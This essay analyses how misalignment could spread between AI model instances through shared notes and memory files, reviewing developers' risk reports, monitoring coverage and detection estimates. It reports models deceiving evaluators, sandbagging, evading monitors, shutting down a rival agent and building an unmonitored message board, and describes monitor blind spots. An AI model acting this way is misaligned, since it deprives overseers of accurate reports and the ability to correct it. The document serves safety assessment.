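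A separate test suggests that Mythos Preview's high rate partly reflects how it handles prefill in general. Anthropic told models to keep a password secret while another model tried to extract it. In most situations, Mythos Preview did about as well as other models or slightly better, but it was more vulnerable to prefill attacks than Opus 4.6. Testers could check this explanation by prefilling harmless oddities, such as a strange way of naming files. If Mythos Preview also continued these about twice as often as Opus 4.6, its 7% rate would be weaker evidence of a tendency specific to sabotage.

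A model can do real damage while role-playing, such as deleting data, but whether it was role-playing affects what a developer should expect next. A model that is playing a part or doing what it thinks the user wants will probably stop when told that the sabotage is unwanted, whereas a model that has adopted the goal may hide it and try to pass it on. The test would provide better evidence if, after each continuation, the user said plainly that the earlier steps were wrong and the grader recorded the model's response.

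### A fault that built up in a memory file

Prefill gives a model its whole history at once, but in deployment the history can build up over many sessions. For example, Anthropic's model organism with the memory file damaged code only after repeated use with the same file, and the audit missed this behaviour.

Audits had done better in earlier exercises. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which a person working with an automated auditing agent identified all three models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage the company but not to conceal it, and flagged neither of the two benign models.

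Anthropic also hadn't trained the memory-file model to conceal its behaviour or to avoid mentioning it in other situations, although it had chosen a fault that would be hard for an audit to find. The audit seems to have failed mainly because its sessions didn't create the history needed to trigger the fault. An ordinary continuation test would probably have failed for the same reason, unless its records happened to include such a memory file.

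Monitoring succeeded because it examined sessions in which the model was already misbehaving, so it didn't have to create the right conditions in advance. Anthropic's tools for monitoring training also flagged the data that produced the fault. This is good evidence for continuing to monitor after release. But because this model wasn't trying to hide, it is only moderate evidence that monitoring would catch one that was.

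A developer whose model uses memory files can make its tests more like the deployment by running a series of sessions that share one file and auditing the later sessions as carefully as the first. This takes longer than running the same number of separate sessions, because each session can start only after the previous one ends.

### A test of several channels

By September 2026, a research fellow working with Kirk and Souly had announced a continuation test that would cover more than one channel. The fellow says some models passed misalignment on in preliminary runs, but has given no figures. UK AISI's most recent listed posts, which run to 1 October, don't include any results.

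The fellow argues that testers should search for the material that influences models most. This helps find weaknesses, because an instance that wanted to spread a goal might also look for the best wording. But the resulting rate would overstate how often misalignment spreads by accident, so a risk report that cites it should explain how the testers chose their material.

Outside testers may not be able to run these tests on newer models before release. Anthropic declined to give AISI early access to Claude Mythos 5.1, according to Financial Times sources cited in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026). A developer that wants results for its risk report may have to run the tests itself.

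### What a better test would measure

None of the published continuation tests checks whether sabotage spreads to a further set of instances. Papadopoulos and colleagues did this for ideologies with their virus chain, and their method could be adapted to sabotage in realistic work. Testers would let each instance finish its task, collect the summary, notes and code it left, and give these to fresh instances with tasks of their own. A control group would get the same tasks with clean versions of the material, to account for misbehaviour that would occur anyway. The difference between the groups would show how much the inherited material contributed, and repeating the process with what the fresh instances left would show whether the effect grows or fades.

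The size of the test should depend on how many readers the channel has. If 200 fresh instances read contaminated notes and none continues the sabotage, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5%. At that rate, R would be 0.3 for notes with 20 readers but 15 for a file that 1,000 instances open. To bring the upper limit on R for that file down to 1, testers would need about 3,000 runs in which no instance continues the sabotage.

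Realistic contexts would also help. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* describes a method that runs a new model on contexts from real production conversations. This avoids most of the clues that reveal a test, and if the sample is representative, coverage depends mainly on how many conversations the developer runs and how well it detects failures. The method is harder to apply to spread because few past conversations will contain inherited sabotage. Testers could add sabotage to real contexts, which would make them somewhat artificial but leave the surrounding files, instructions and tools genuine.

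The grader should record whether the model told a person, told only another agent, quietly repaired the damage, worked around it or built on it. AISI's results also suggest running the developer's monitor during the test, once with access to the model's reasoning and once without, since Mythos Preview's output often concealed what it had reasoned about. If the monitor stopped nine out of ten instances that continued the misaligned behaviour before anyone read their work, an R of 1.4 would fall to 0.14.

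## What published risk reports say about spread

Anthropic's April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview has about two pages on how misalignment might spread between instances. The section, "Constraints on the propagation of complex plans and of context-dependent misalignment", comes at the end of the part on monitoring and security. It addresses the part of the risk formula that covers the chance that an attempt would succeed.

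The section considers whether instances might pass on an unusual piece of text that makes its readers misaligned, or a complex plan for causing a major incident, including signals for coordinating the steps. Anthropic expects the way it deploys the model to prevent wide sharing of such material in many cases, both between instances and across compactions in one long session. The section doesn't discuss mistaken assumptions or copied habits. Its argument wouldn't directly apply to the note about broken validation in the import example, because that note was neither complex nor unusual.

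### Why Anthropic considered the risk low

Anthropic gives the example of a Claude Code instance that comes across information triggering context-dependent misalignment. The instance could try to pass on its new objectives by pushing code, sending internal messages or asking users to post on social media for it. Anthropic argues that these channels all carry text and are monitored by either its automated pipeline or its employees. It accepts that models might write text that people can't interpret, or find a channel that nobody watches. But it considers this risk low, because Mythos Preview didn't seem to use encoded reasoning during reinforcement learning and recent models often struggle to write ciphers that a monitor couldn't decode.

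The pipeline's coverage depends on the software an instance runs in. For most internal users of the most common agent software, one monitor reads all output that comes with extended reasoning, and another reads both input and output for a quarter of the steps in which an instance takes an action. Inputs and outputs both matter for spread because a contaminated note appears in the output of the instance that writes it and in the input of every instance that reads it. Coverage is much thinner elsewhere. The monitor that reads inputs samples only 0.2% of other internal traffic that shows signs of tool use.

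The pipeline also leaves out reinforcement learning and most evaluations, although Anthropic keeps logs that it can search later. OpenAI's agents built their message board during an evaluation. A developer that claims to monitor the channels should therefore specify which uses of the model it monitors.

Anthropic also tested whether the monitors detect attacks. A METR staff member spent three weeks trying to evade them, and the best strategy worked almost every time. Against attacks written by models, the monitors succeeded in 14 of 15 cases. The cases varied in how much the model knew about the staff member's best strategy. Anthropic acknowledges that its defences rely "to a significant extent on security by obscurity", since they would be weaker against a model that knew their gaps.

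Anthropic expects the defences to work less well if someone poisons the training data with detailed instructions for evading them. A shared memory file could also carry such instructions if one instance found a gap in the defences and wrote it down. In the section on spread, Anthropic considers something like this only for planning outside the company.

If a large piece of misalignment-relevant information reached hundreds of instances over a few days, Anthropic thinks an employee or a safety researcher would probably come across it. It claims only that this limits the risk from attacks that take days and attacks whose damage the company can undo.

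Much depends on how unusual the information looks. The monitor that reads inputs flags about 1% of ordinary internal traffic, and a second stage discards 95% of what it flags. Suppose that 300 instances read a note that looks no more suspicious than ordinary work. Even if the monitor checked all 300, the chance that any of them would get through both stages is only about 14%:

1 − (1 − 0.01 × 0.05)³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.14

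An openly malicious message should be much easier to catch. When Anthropic inserted five transcripts of staged attacks into a day's traffic, the second stage surfaced four of them. But the pipeline failed to surface two real incidents in which Mythos Preview accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs. The monitor had flagged both, and Anthropic thinks the second stage probably dropped them because it concentrates on high-risk pathways. The second stage might also drop reports of a bad habit that didn't look like sabotage.

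Employees may notice what the pipeline misses, but there is less evidence about how reliably they do. Anthropic wrote in its February 2026 Risk Report that it had put "only modest effort" into evaluating staff reports of bad behaviour. Noticing a problem may not be enough either, as the early sightings of the OpenAI agents' message board showed.

Anthropic also expects early attempts to spread misalignment to be detected. The first instance to pass on a plan or a triggering text might reach too few others to cause harm but still get caught, or it might cause misalignment that is easy to detect. Anthropic considers both outcomes likely but cites no experiment. The work of Papadopoulos and colleagues gives the first possibility some support, because openly harmful ideologies rarely spread among well-trained models. The OpenAI case is evidence against it for requests that readers have their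 own reasons to answer.

Finally, the section deals with agents that communicate over the open internet, where there is less monitoring. Anthropic considered this risk low because few outsiders could use Mythos Preview. If misalignment spread outside the company and then returned, the resulting actions would face the same oversight as any others. Agents planning outside the company might find ways around that oversight, but Anthropic thought this would take more care and strategic skill than Mythos Preview usually showed. The argument from limited access would no longer hold after a general release, even if the model stayed the same.

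In the Redwood Research post on risk reports, Mallen agrees with the overall conclusion and thinks the analysis is largely good. He says a key premise is that the model is weak at stealthy long-term planning, and he expects this weakness to stop being a barrier soon. In Anthropic's own tests, Mythos Preview already sometimes completed a hidden side task undetected while writing out long reasoning, which no earlier model had done, although its success rate was still low.

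### How far the argument reaches

Mallen's main criticism is that the section seems ad hoc. He worries that Anthropic is neglecting the risk in its wider thinking, because none of the later sections refer to it. This is slightly too strong, because Anthropic does refer to spread when it assesses one pathway, targeted undermining of safety research. It doubts that the unusual contexts behind such behaviour would "spread beyond rare isolated incidents" without this becoming obvious, and it cites the section on spread to argue that coordinating sabotage across many contexts would be difficult. Anthropic doesn't cite the section when it assesses the other five pathways.

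Anthropic's risk report for Mythos Preview comes close to describing spread when it discusses whether the model could poison a future model's training data. Anthropic argues that one misaligned instance wouldn't be enough, because Mythos Preview would need to produce more data than fits in a single transcript. It makes an exception for an instance that also plants malicious instructions in a widely used internal tool. Every instance using that tool would then read the instructions, which would be deployment-time spread through a single file. Anthropic refers back to the safeguards it lists for earlier pathways and doesn't estimate how many instances would read the file.

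The same pathway excludes the ordinary transfer of dispositions that can happen when a developer trains a new model on an older model's output. Anthropic's reasons are that developers know about this effect and will probably allow for it, and that it doesn't result from a misaligned action by the older model. The exclusion makes sense in a report about harmful actions, but it leaves out part of the weight-update channel, through which a disposition could spread without any instance intending it.

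Spread is also missing from the overall alignment assessment. Anthropic concludes with moderate confidence that Mythos Preview has no unknown propensities that would increase the risk. It acknowledges that testing may have missed some rare ones, and thinks the remaining risk of this kind comes from changes in how the company uses the model, such as heavy use of a new tool that brings out behaviour nobody has seen. Anthropic therefore recognises that new inputs can change what the model does, but it considers only changes that people make to those inputs, not what instances write for one another.

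The treatment of monitoring contains a calculation that spread would complicate. Anthropic wants to show that a model that attacks at all will probably attack more than once, which gives the monitors several chances to catch it. If the model has n good opportunities and attacks on each with independent probability p, the chance of exactly one attack is

np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

The probability of exactly one attack is highest when p = 1/n, and approaches 1/e, or about 37%, as n grows. So for large n, even a model that chose the ideal rate would have about a 63% chance of either not attacking or attacking more than once.

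Instances that read one another's notes don't make independent decisions. If an instance uses a note to recruit others to the attack, there will be more attempts and so more chances to catch one. If it uses the note to tell them that the attack has succeeded and they should hold back, the probability of exactly one attack rises well above 37%. Anthropic makes an exception for attacks that change weights or prompts to discourage later attacks. This covers a planted instruction to hold back, but Anthropic doesn't connect the exception to its section on spread.

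### The February reports and the pilot

Mallen credits only the Mythos Preview report with discussing spread for a particular deployment, but Anthropic had published most of the argument two months earlier, in its February 2026 *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6. That report has a section with the same title as the one in the Mythos Preview report, and Anthropic reused the section's text in its first full Risk Report later that month.

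Some of the February claims were stronger. Anthropic described the channels as monitored plain text and didn't mention unreadable messages or undiscovered channels. It argued that most routes to catastrophe would take at least a few days to become irreversible, so the company could probably stop the spread in time. It also thought an instance that became misaligned was very unlikely to have the means to cause a catastrophe within a single context. By April, Anthropic had dropped that last claim and limited the argument about time to slow attacks and recoverable damage.

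Monitoring improved over the same period. In February, automated monitoring covered at least 10% of the prompts that most staff sent to Claude Code, and by April it covered most prompts from the common agent software. The April argument therefore relied on better monitoring and on slightly weaker assumptions about what the model couldn't do.

The paragraph on external channels was also new in April, although it would have been more useful in February. The February report covered Opus 4.6, which had more outside users than the April model and which Anthropic expected the general public, major governments and other AI developers to use. Anthropic had no monitoring aimed at sabotage outside the company and relied on users and researchers to report problems. The February section on spread mentioned only one external channel, that an instance might ask users to post on social media.

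The February reports offered some further evidence about communication within a session. Anthropic thought Opus 4.6 probably couldn't hide complex plans in messages to other instances. It thought the same limit probably applied in sessions that used memory, compaction or subagents (instances that another instance assigns part of a task). But it expected this "without direct evidence", inferring it from tests of the model's reasoning.

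The February Risk Report also named spread as a remaining risk in one of its eight pathways, sabotage of decisions within major governments. Anthropic mentioned "self-propagating forms of context-sensitive misalignment" there and judged both their likelihood and their effectiveness to be very limited. It could see little of how governments used its models, so it couldn't rely on monitoring as it did inside the company. The April report covered only use inside Anthropic and left out this pathway, including the remark about self-propagation.

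Spread could also weaken an argument Anthropic made in February, when it rated the model's lack of propensity a "strong" mitigating factor for diffuse sandbagging, poisoning training data and sabotage of government decisions. Anthropic reasoned that a model would need consistent dangerous goals to misbehave often in independent contexts, and it had evidence against such goals. But contexts that contain the same note aren't independent, so misbehaviour could become frequent without consistent goals in the weights. In April, Anthropic lowered its rating for sandbagging and data poisoning to "moderate" because it was less confident in the alignment of Mythos Preview, which was more capable and sometimes took reckless measures to finish a task. It didn't give spread as a reason.

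Anthropic's pilot report (2025) has no section on spread. Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4 against nine pathways and relied on three claims about the model: it was unreliable on tasks that needed more than tens of minutes of independent work, it couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, and it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed stable across interactions. Anthropic added that the model might still take clearly misaligned actions in rare, isolated contexts. A long chain of deliberate spread was unlikely with a model that unreliable. But spread through a mistaken note or a copied habit requires much less skill, so the three claims would give less reassurance about it.

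### The August 2026 report

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic published a risk report on Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased internal model that it calls Model 2. Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", according to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*. The article attributes the change to controlled tests in which Mythos 5 misled evaluators about the quality of its work and tried to get around restrictions. In a test where several Claude agents shared a workspace and competed for resources, Mythos 5 shut down a rival agent. This interaction was harmful, but it isn't an example of spread, because no disposition passed from one agent to another.

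Anthropic also reorganised its argument. The April report covered monitoring, then measures that block actions, then the propagation of plans and misalignment. An appendix to the August report covers monitoring, then blocking, then a list of limitations. None of the eight main claims has propagation in its title, though the subject could still come up under another heading, most naturally claim 5.1, which concerns reversible threats from use inside the company. The report does include at least one case of spread, that of the agents that copied an objection from a shared notebook.

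The eight claims sort misalignment by whether Anthropic knows about it and by whether it is pervasive or context-dependent. Anthropic expresses a different degree of confidence for each kind:

| Kind of misalignment | How likely or harmful Anthropic expects it to be | Whether safeguards would prevent catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown and context-dependent | Expected harm is low for severe cases | Likely |
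| Unknown and pervasive | Very unlikely for severe cases | Somewhat likely |

The last column applies mainly to use inside the company. Anthropic considers catastrophic harm from known and context-dependent misalignment less likely in outside use than in internal use, but is less confident that safeguards would prevent such harm in outside use.

Spread is hard to place in this scheme because it can make context-dependent misalignment nearly pervasive, and Anthropic has less confidence in its safeguards when misalignment is pervasive.

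For pervasive misalignment, Anthropic therefore relies heavily on the claim that a severe case is very unlikely to exist. It supports this with its experience of earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, the way it trained these models and the results of the alignment assessment. Apart from the experience with earlier models, this evidence is about what training produced and provides little information about what might build up in shared files during months of use. Anthropic lists as a limitation that some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects, and misalignment that spreads would be a good example.

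In its August report, Anthropic still claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, but it lists as a limitation that these capabilities may be stronger than it believes. The April argument about spread also depended on models lacking strong covert capabilities, so a developer who reuses that argument for a newer model needs new evidence that that model lacks them too.

Outside reviewers had limited ability to check any of this. Jurkovic and colleagues agreed to review the misalignment section before Anthropic announced new arrangements for independent evaluators, and they didn't have the access to information that the announcement describes. They expect different terms in future. A reviewer with better access could ask for records of which instances read one another's work. No published report so far provides these records.

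Anthropic has also studied groups of agents outside its risk reports. Its *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), published the day before the August report, describes coordination failures, collusion and sabotage in experiments with swarms of Claude agents. In it, Anthropic warns that harmless quirks in individual agents might compound into unwanted outcomes for the whole system. This warning is closer to the spread of habits and mistakes than the April report, which focuses on complex plans.

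### Other developers

Mallen's May 2026 comparison of other companies covers the main safety document for one model from each. In the Redwood Research post, he notes that *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a general paper on Google DeepMind's research approach, had acknowledged some related concerns about "goal drift". But the company's system card for Gemini 3.1 didn't apply them to that model. Readers can learn from a general discussion that a company knows about the problem, but not how many instances of a given model share a memory file or who monitors it.

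Mallen found no mention of spread in Meta's report on Muse Spark either. The omission matters more there than in a system card, because a reader may assume the report's overall judgement about loss of control covers the whole deployment.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 included monitoring information that an analysis of spread would need, but no argument about spread based on it. OpenAI's later account of the Hugging Face attack mentioned agents adopting one another's goals, but only to explain a past incident. An assessment of future risk would also have to estimate how often this could happen again and identify what would stop it.

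Mallen's findings apply to these particular documents and don't show what the companies have assessed privately or published since. The table gives the date of each document, or of his assessment where he is the source:

| Date | Document | Treatment of spread |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Anthropic, pilot report on Claude Opus 4 | No section on spread |
| February 2026 | Anthropic, sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 | A section on complex plans and context-dependent misalignment |
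| February 2026 | Anthropic, first full Risk Report | The same section, with self-propagating misalignment named as a remaining risk in government use |
| April 2026 | Anthropic, report on Claude Mythos Preview | A longer section that adds external channels. One of six pathways cites it, but the overall assessment doesn't |
| Assessed May 2026 | Google DeepMind, system card for Gemini 3.1 | No substantive analysis of loss of control, according to Redwood Research. A separate general paper discusses goal drift |
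| Assessed May 2026 | xAI, model card for Grok 4.1 | No substantive analysis of loss of control, according to Redwood Research |
| Assessed May 2026 | OpenAI, system card for GPT-5.5 | Relevant evidence, including on monitoring, but no substantive analysis, according to Redwood Research |
| Assessed May 2026 | Meta, safety report on Muse Spark | An overall assessment of loss of control that doesn't mention spread, according to Redwood Research |
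| August 2026 | Anthropic, Risk Report on Mythos 5 and Model 2 | Describes the notebook case. None of the eight main claims is specifically about spread |

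## How to argue the case in a risk report, with a worked estimate

A developer who adds spread to its next risk report has little to copy, since even Anthropic's most detailed treatment deals only with complex plans and unusual triggers. The argument can be fairly short, though. It needs five claims:

1. Triggers are rare, so few instances become misaligned in the first place.
2. Few instances would pass the misalignment on.
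3. Monitors or staff would notice the transmission.
4. The response would come in time.
5. Any harm before then would be limited.

### What would support each claim

To show that triggers are rare, a developer has to report how many sessions it checked and how many failures it found. If it found none, a reader can use the 3/n rule to calculate an upper bound on the failure rate. Sessions that resemble the deployment are better evidence, and replaying production conversations measures misbehaviour more accurately, according to the research round-up *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of May and June*. An average over all sessions can still mislead if, as Mallen expects, triggers come with unusually ambitious tasks. If such tasks make up 1% of sessions, 3,000 randomly chosen sessions without failures include only about 30 of them. The upper bound is then 0.1% for all sessions but about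 10% for ambitious tasks.

A developer who claims that few instances would pass the misalignment on needs an upper limit on R for each channel. Continuation tests can estimate the chance that a reader adopts the behaviour and passes it on, and access logs can show the number of readers. A developer can also reduce the number of readers. Redwood Research suggests several independent memory banks instead of one, some instances without any memory, and periodic deletion. A reviewer can check these arrangements without knowing anything about the model's motives, so this claim is probably the best of the five to build on. But shared memory is useful, so a developer may not want to give up much of it.

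To support the claim that someone would notice, the report should give the share of each channel that the monitors read and the number of planted test messages that reached a person. Redwood Research also proposes using a copy of the model without access to the shared memory as a monitor. The notes that affected the working instances couldn't affect this monitor, but it might miss bad actions because it would lack the context those instances had.

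Whether the response would come in time depends on how fast the misalignment spreads and how long the company takes to close a channel after the first warning. A drill could measure how long closing a channel takes. In April, Anthropic said that it had not evaluated how well its follow-up investigations catch misaligned behaviour or find effective fixes. Staff report strange behaviour on the company's internal Slack and decide how much effort it deserves. They are less likely to investigate rare failures with no clear path to a major incident, which is how spread would look at the beginning.

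Finally, the claim about limited harm depends on what the affected instances are allowed to do and which of their actions are irreversible. Anthropic points out that a single successful rogue deployment could have serious consequences, for example if it quickly stole model weights or tampered with the monitoring pipeline. The number of affected instances matters little for actions like these.

Anthropic argued in August that, for most harm from use inside the company, a model would probably make several attempts, monitors would catch at least one, and the company would then prevent the harm. This argument holds only if staff recognise the caught attempt as a warning. Mowshowitz doubts that the dangerous kind of misalignment would look different from the kinds the company already detects and tolerates. If staff see a dozen skipped permission checks every week, they won't infer from one more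 that a habit is spreading.

A developer could avoid most of this argument by showing that its safeguards would work even if every instance were an adversary from the start. As Redwood Research notes, that situation is strictly more dangerous than spread, so safeguards that could handle it would handle spread too. But this standard is very demanding. Anthropic claims only that its safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophe from unknown pervasive misalignment, and Mowshowitz rejects even that claim, because misalignment that had become pervasive unnoticed would already have got past the safeguards meant to catch it.

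### Mallen's two proposals

In the Redwood Research post on risk reports, Mallen proposes that Anthropic add a risk pathway for misalignment spreading between instances, and that its overall alignment assessment discuss how stable the model's motivations will be during the deployment. He urges other companies to take similar steps.

Spread would fit the format Anthropic already uses for other pathways. The company describes how a misaligned action could lead to harm and roughly how frequent and complex the actions would need to be, then grades each mitigating factor. For spread, a single action might be enough, such as leaving one well-placed note. The complexity would range from very low, for a habit that other instances copy, to very high, for an instance that secretly alters the servers other instances run on.

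Spread can count as a pathway even though it isn't a harm in itself, because Anthropic describes its existing pathways as intermediate outcomes that create the conditions for something worse. Spread could also contribute to sabotage, data poisoning and most of the other pathways, so the same risk could be counted twice. The report can avoid this by using the new pathway to estimate how likely misalignment is to become widespread, and the others to consider what widespread misalignment would do.

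Mallen thinks the closest existing pathway is a persistent rogue internal deployment, but misalignment can spread without one. Anthropic lists several factors against a rogue deployment, including that staff would notice chips running unapproved work. That doesn't protect against a bad note in a shared file, because every instance that reads the note is doing approved work on approved machines. Mallen finds all the mitigating factors for the rogue deployment pathway weak as currently argued, and Anthropic graded three of the four "weak".

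His other proposal addresses the assumption that a model's motivations at the start of a deployment represent its motivations throughout. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* explains that this assumption comes from testing a fixed object, for which results stay valid until the developer's next update. A model that learns continually is not fixed. A model with fixed weights and a growing memory is an intermediate case.

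A developer could test stability by running the same audit twice, once on fresh instances and once on instances given copies of the memory files and shared code from several months of real use. For a new model, the files and code would have to come from its predecessor. Any difference in behaviour would show how much the accumulated material matters. The developer could then state in the overall assessment which kinds of memory and which uses it covers, and how long they expect it to hold.

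### Whether the model lacks the planning and stealth

The most common argument for expecting little spread, and the one with the most test evidence, is that the model isn't capable enough to spread misalignment deliberately without someone noticing. When Anthropic told Mythos Preview to attempt hidden side tasks only if it was confident of success, the best version of the instruction led it to attempt just one task in the main benchmark, where it succeeded undetected about 35% of the time. In a second benchmark, with the same instruction, it attempted fewer tasks but also succeeded less often at those it tried. So it wasn't reliable at judging when it would succeed.

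Anthropic also tested whether models could take a harmless action at a chosen low rate, since a model that misbehaved very rarely might escape an audit. Mythos Preview did worse at this than the two previous models. In realistic settings without an obvious source of randomness, none of the models could do it. An instance trying to spread a goal would face similar problems, because it would have to choose a good moment and leave a message that later instances understood but monitors didn't.

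In the Redwood Research post, Mallen writes that he expects this argument to fail soon, partly because models are starting to show signs of being able to launch persistent rogue deployments. An instance in such a deployment might move through the company's systems and change memory files, standing instructions or requests to the model. It might even tamper with the servers that run the model by adding steering vectors, which push a model's internal activity in a chosen direction. Sandboxes and code review make this harder, but models are getting better at finding exploits.

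The tests also don't closely match the tasks that spread would require, and a model could underperform on them on purpose. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely, but in one transcript from a different evaluation, Mythos Preview chose a worse-scoring answer to look less suspicious. The argument also covers only deliberate spread and leaves out copied habits.

A direct test would give some instances a harmless goal and tell them to pass it to other instances through the developer's channels without alerting the monitors. The argument would fail if the goal regularly reached other instances undetected, or if an instance in real use sent others a hidden message without being told to. If neither happens, a developer can reasonably rely on the argument for that model, but should repeat the test for the next one.

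### Whether earlier deployments are a guide

Developers can also cite the clean record of earlier models. That record can cover far more real use than any test could.

Anthropic also argues that the absence of warning signs in its earlier models suggests its training process tends not to produce misaligned goals, since those models couldn't have hidden such goals reliably across so much use. When its researchers deliberately trained misaligned models, small changes to the normal process didn't readily lead to coherent or subtle misalignment, though those experiments used much weaker models. Anthropic gave the argument less weight for Mythos Preview than before because the gain in capability was unusually large.

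That argument is reasonable for what training produces, but it is less informative about what builds up afterwards. To address spread, it needs a different premise, which Mallen states as there having been no attempts at spread in previous deployments, "even in non-adversarial ways". Anthropic can no longer use this version of the argument because of the shared notebook case.

A developer with no recorded cases of spread has to show that it would have noticed one. A search for stolen passwords, for example, could miss a habit that one instance copied from another. The developer also has to show that the new deployment resembles the old one in how many instances share a file, how long they work and what access they have. A large change in any of these would invalidate the argument, even if the model's weights stayed the same.

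Behaviour may also change suddenly as capability grows. Mowshowitz expects tipping points because a model that understands the consequences of getting caught may not try a strategy until long after it becomes capable of it. This is speculative, but a long clean record can't rule it out, because such a model would also have a clean record until the tipping point.

### Whether attempts would coincide with good opportunities

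An instance that becomes misaligned by chance doesn't choose when this happens, so it will probably be doing routine work with limited access and few readers. Its attempt to spread misalignment should therefore fail or get caught. Anthropic reasons similarly about narrow misalignment in general. It expects that if only unusual inputs elicit the misalignment, those inputs will rarely coincide with the best opportunities to do harm.

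The argument works well if triggers and opportunities are independent. Suppose, for illustration, that one session in 100,000 contains a trigger and one in 1,000 offers a good opportunity to spread misalignment. In 10 million sessions, the expected number with both is 0.1. But if triggers are 50 times as common in sessions with a good opportunity as in sessions overall, the expected number is five.

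Anthropic concedes that there may be some correlation between situations that look like good opportunities and a model's propensity to act on them, and there are reasons to expect one. Mallen points out that a misaligned instance might not try without a good opportunity, and he adds in the Redwood Research post that catching early attempts wouldn't clearly rule out a later success. An ambitious task with wide access could also both trigger misalignment and provide the opportunity to act on it. In the OpenAI incident, the agents with impossible tasks were also the most likely to find the message board.

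Testers can check for the connection by giving a model the same task several times with different levels of access, numbers of readers and apparent monitoring. If misbehaviour becomes more common as the opportunity improves, a developer can't multiply the two rates as if they were independent. This argument has the least direct evidence of the four, and a report shouldn't give it much weight until someone has run such a test on the model in question.

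### Whether monitored text would reveal it

As long as models communicate in ordinary text and developers monitor most of it, anything that spreads has to appear in monitored text, often many times. Mallen's main reservation, which he calls minor and speculative, is that some cues may be too subtle for a monitor to detect.

A more ordinary problem is that a monitor can read a text that matters and fail to flag it. In one of Anthropic's harder tests, its monitor caught 87% of bad transcripts. The rate fell to 63% when 200,000 tokens of harmless work came before the bad behaviour, and to 32% when another 200,000 followed it. The company says the last condition is less like real use, where the monitor runs many times during a transcript. Even so, the monitor did worst on long transcripts, and spread is most likely in long work.

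Real cases can also be lost after the first flag. According to Mowshowitz, the second stage of Anthropic's pipeline in the August report cut false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two of the tests it also discarded most of the real cases. He thinks this would probably be fine if the losses were random, because the pipeline would still catch repeated misbehaviour, but he worries that they follow a pattern. He also objects that Anthropic doesn't monitor steps in which the model uses no tools, because misaligned behaviour can develop undetected in any predictable gap.

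Gaps in monitoring may not stay secret. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of May and June* describes research in which models trained on descriptions of monitors learned to evade them. Anthropic omits the details of its monitoring weaknesses from the public version of its report, partly to keep them out of future training data. That is sensible, but public readers therefore can't judge the most important gaps for themselves.

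A developer can test the argument by planting harmless but recognisable messages in each real channel and counting how many reach a researcher. Some should be mundane, such as a note telling instances to skip a check, because a monitor that catches only overtly malicious messages would miss the more likely case. The argument fails for any channel where most of the planted messages go unnoticed, even if the monitor works well in others.

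### An illustrative estimate

All the numbers in this example are assumptions. Suppose that one instance becomes misaligned and affects two others, each of which affects two more, and so on. After eight further rounds, the total is

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 256 = 2⁹ − 1 = 511 instances

Suppose also that each affected instance has a 1% chance of detection, independently of the others. The chance that monitors miss all 511 is then

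0.99⁵¹¹ ≈ 0.6%

A developer could stop there and conclude that detection is almost certain. But the calculation assumes that monitors cover the channel. If there is a 5% chance that they don't cover it at all, the chance of missing every instance becomes

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.006 ≈ 5.6%

The table shows how the two estimates compare as the chain grows:

| Rounds after the first instance | Total affected | Chance of no detection if the channel is monitored | Chance of no detection with a 5% chance that it isn't |
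|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 99% | 99% |
| 2 | 7 | 93% | 94% |
| 4 | 31 | 73% | 75% |
| 6 | 127 | 28% | 32% |
| 8 | 511 | 0.6% | 5.6% |

For the first few rounds, the possible blind spot makes little difference because monitors would probably miss such a small chain anyway. By the eighth round, the blind spot accounts for almost all the remaining risk. Doubling the detection rate to 2% would lower the final figure only from 5.6% to 5.0%, and perfect detection on monitored channels would still leave it at 5%. Halving the chance of a blind spot would lower the final figure to 3.1%.

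It matters a great deal that all the instances share the blind spot. Anthropic acknowledges gaps in its monitoring but thinks they probably act like a fixed reduction in the detection rate, because Mythos Preview doesn't seem to know where they are. That would be right if gaps affected instances at random. Losing 5% of coverage at random would reduce the detection rate from 1% to 0.95%, and the chance of missing all 511 instances would be about 0.8%. But if the contaminated note is in a file that the monitors never read, every instance that picks it up there has the same gap, even if the model doesn't know about it.

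Blind spots can also be partial. Suppose that monitors catch a suspicious message 1.9% of the time and a dull one 0.1% of the time, and that the two kinds are equally likely. The average detection rate is still 1%, but the chance of missing all 511 instances rises from 0.6% to about 30%, because a whole chain usually carries the same kind of message. A report that uses only the average rate could therefore understate that chance by a factor of 50.

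The lesson about blind spots doesn't always hold. If the monitors had only a 0.1% chance of catching each message, they would have about a 62% chance of missing the whole chain, and improving them would help much more than finding unmonitored channels. A developer should work out which case applies before deciding what to fix.

A 5% chance of a blind spot isn't obviously pessimistic. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic attributes three intrusions by its models to a misconfigured outside test environment that gave them internet access. Mowshowitz counts 141,006 instances of such unintended access and notes that Anthropic found out only through a large review prompted by events at OpenAI. OpenAI had suitable monitors but wasn't running them on the evaluations in which its agents set up their message board. In both cases, one mistake affected many runs at once.

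Random sampling is a partial remedy that takes fairly little work, and Mowshowitz recommends giving every output some chance of review, however harmless it seems. If monitors read a random 0.2% of the otherwise unmonitored channel and recognised every contaminated message they read, the overall chance of missing the chain would fall from 5.6% to about 2.4%. Perfect detection everywhere else would reduce it by less. No real monitor would recognise every contaminated message, however, so the actual improvement would be smaller.

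Reducing R helps in a different way. If each affected instance affects only 0.5 others on average, the expected total is

1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2 instances

Monitors with a 1% detection rate would miss a chain this short about 98% of the time, but the chain would affect few instances. A low chance of detection therefore isn't always a bad sign, and a report should give it together with the number of instances affected.

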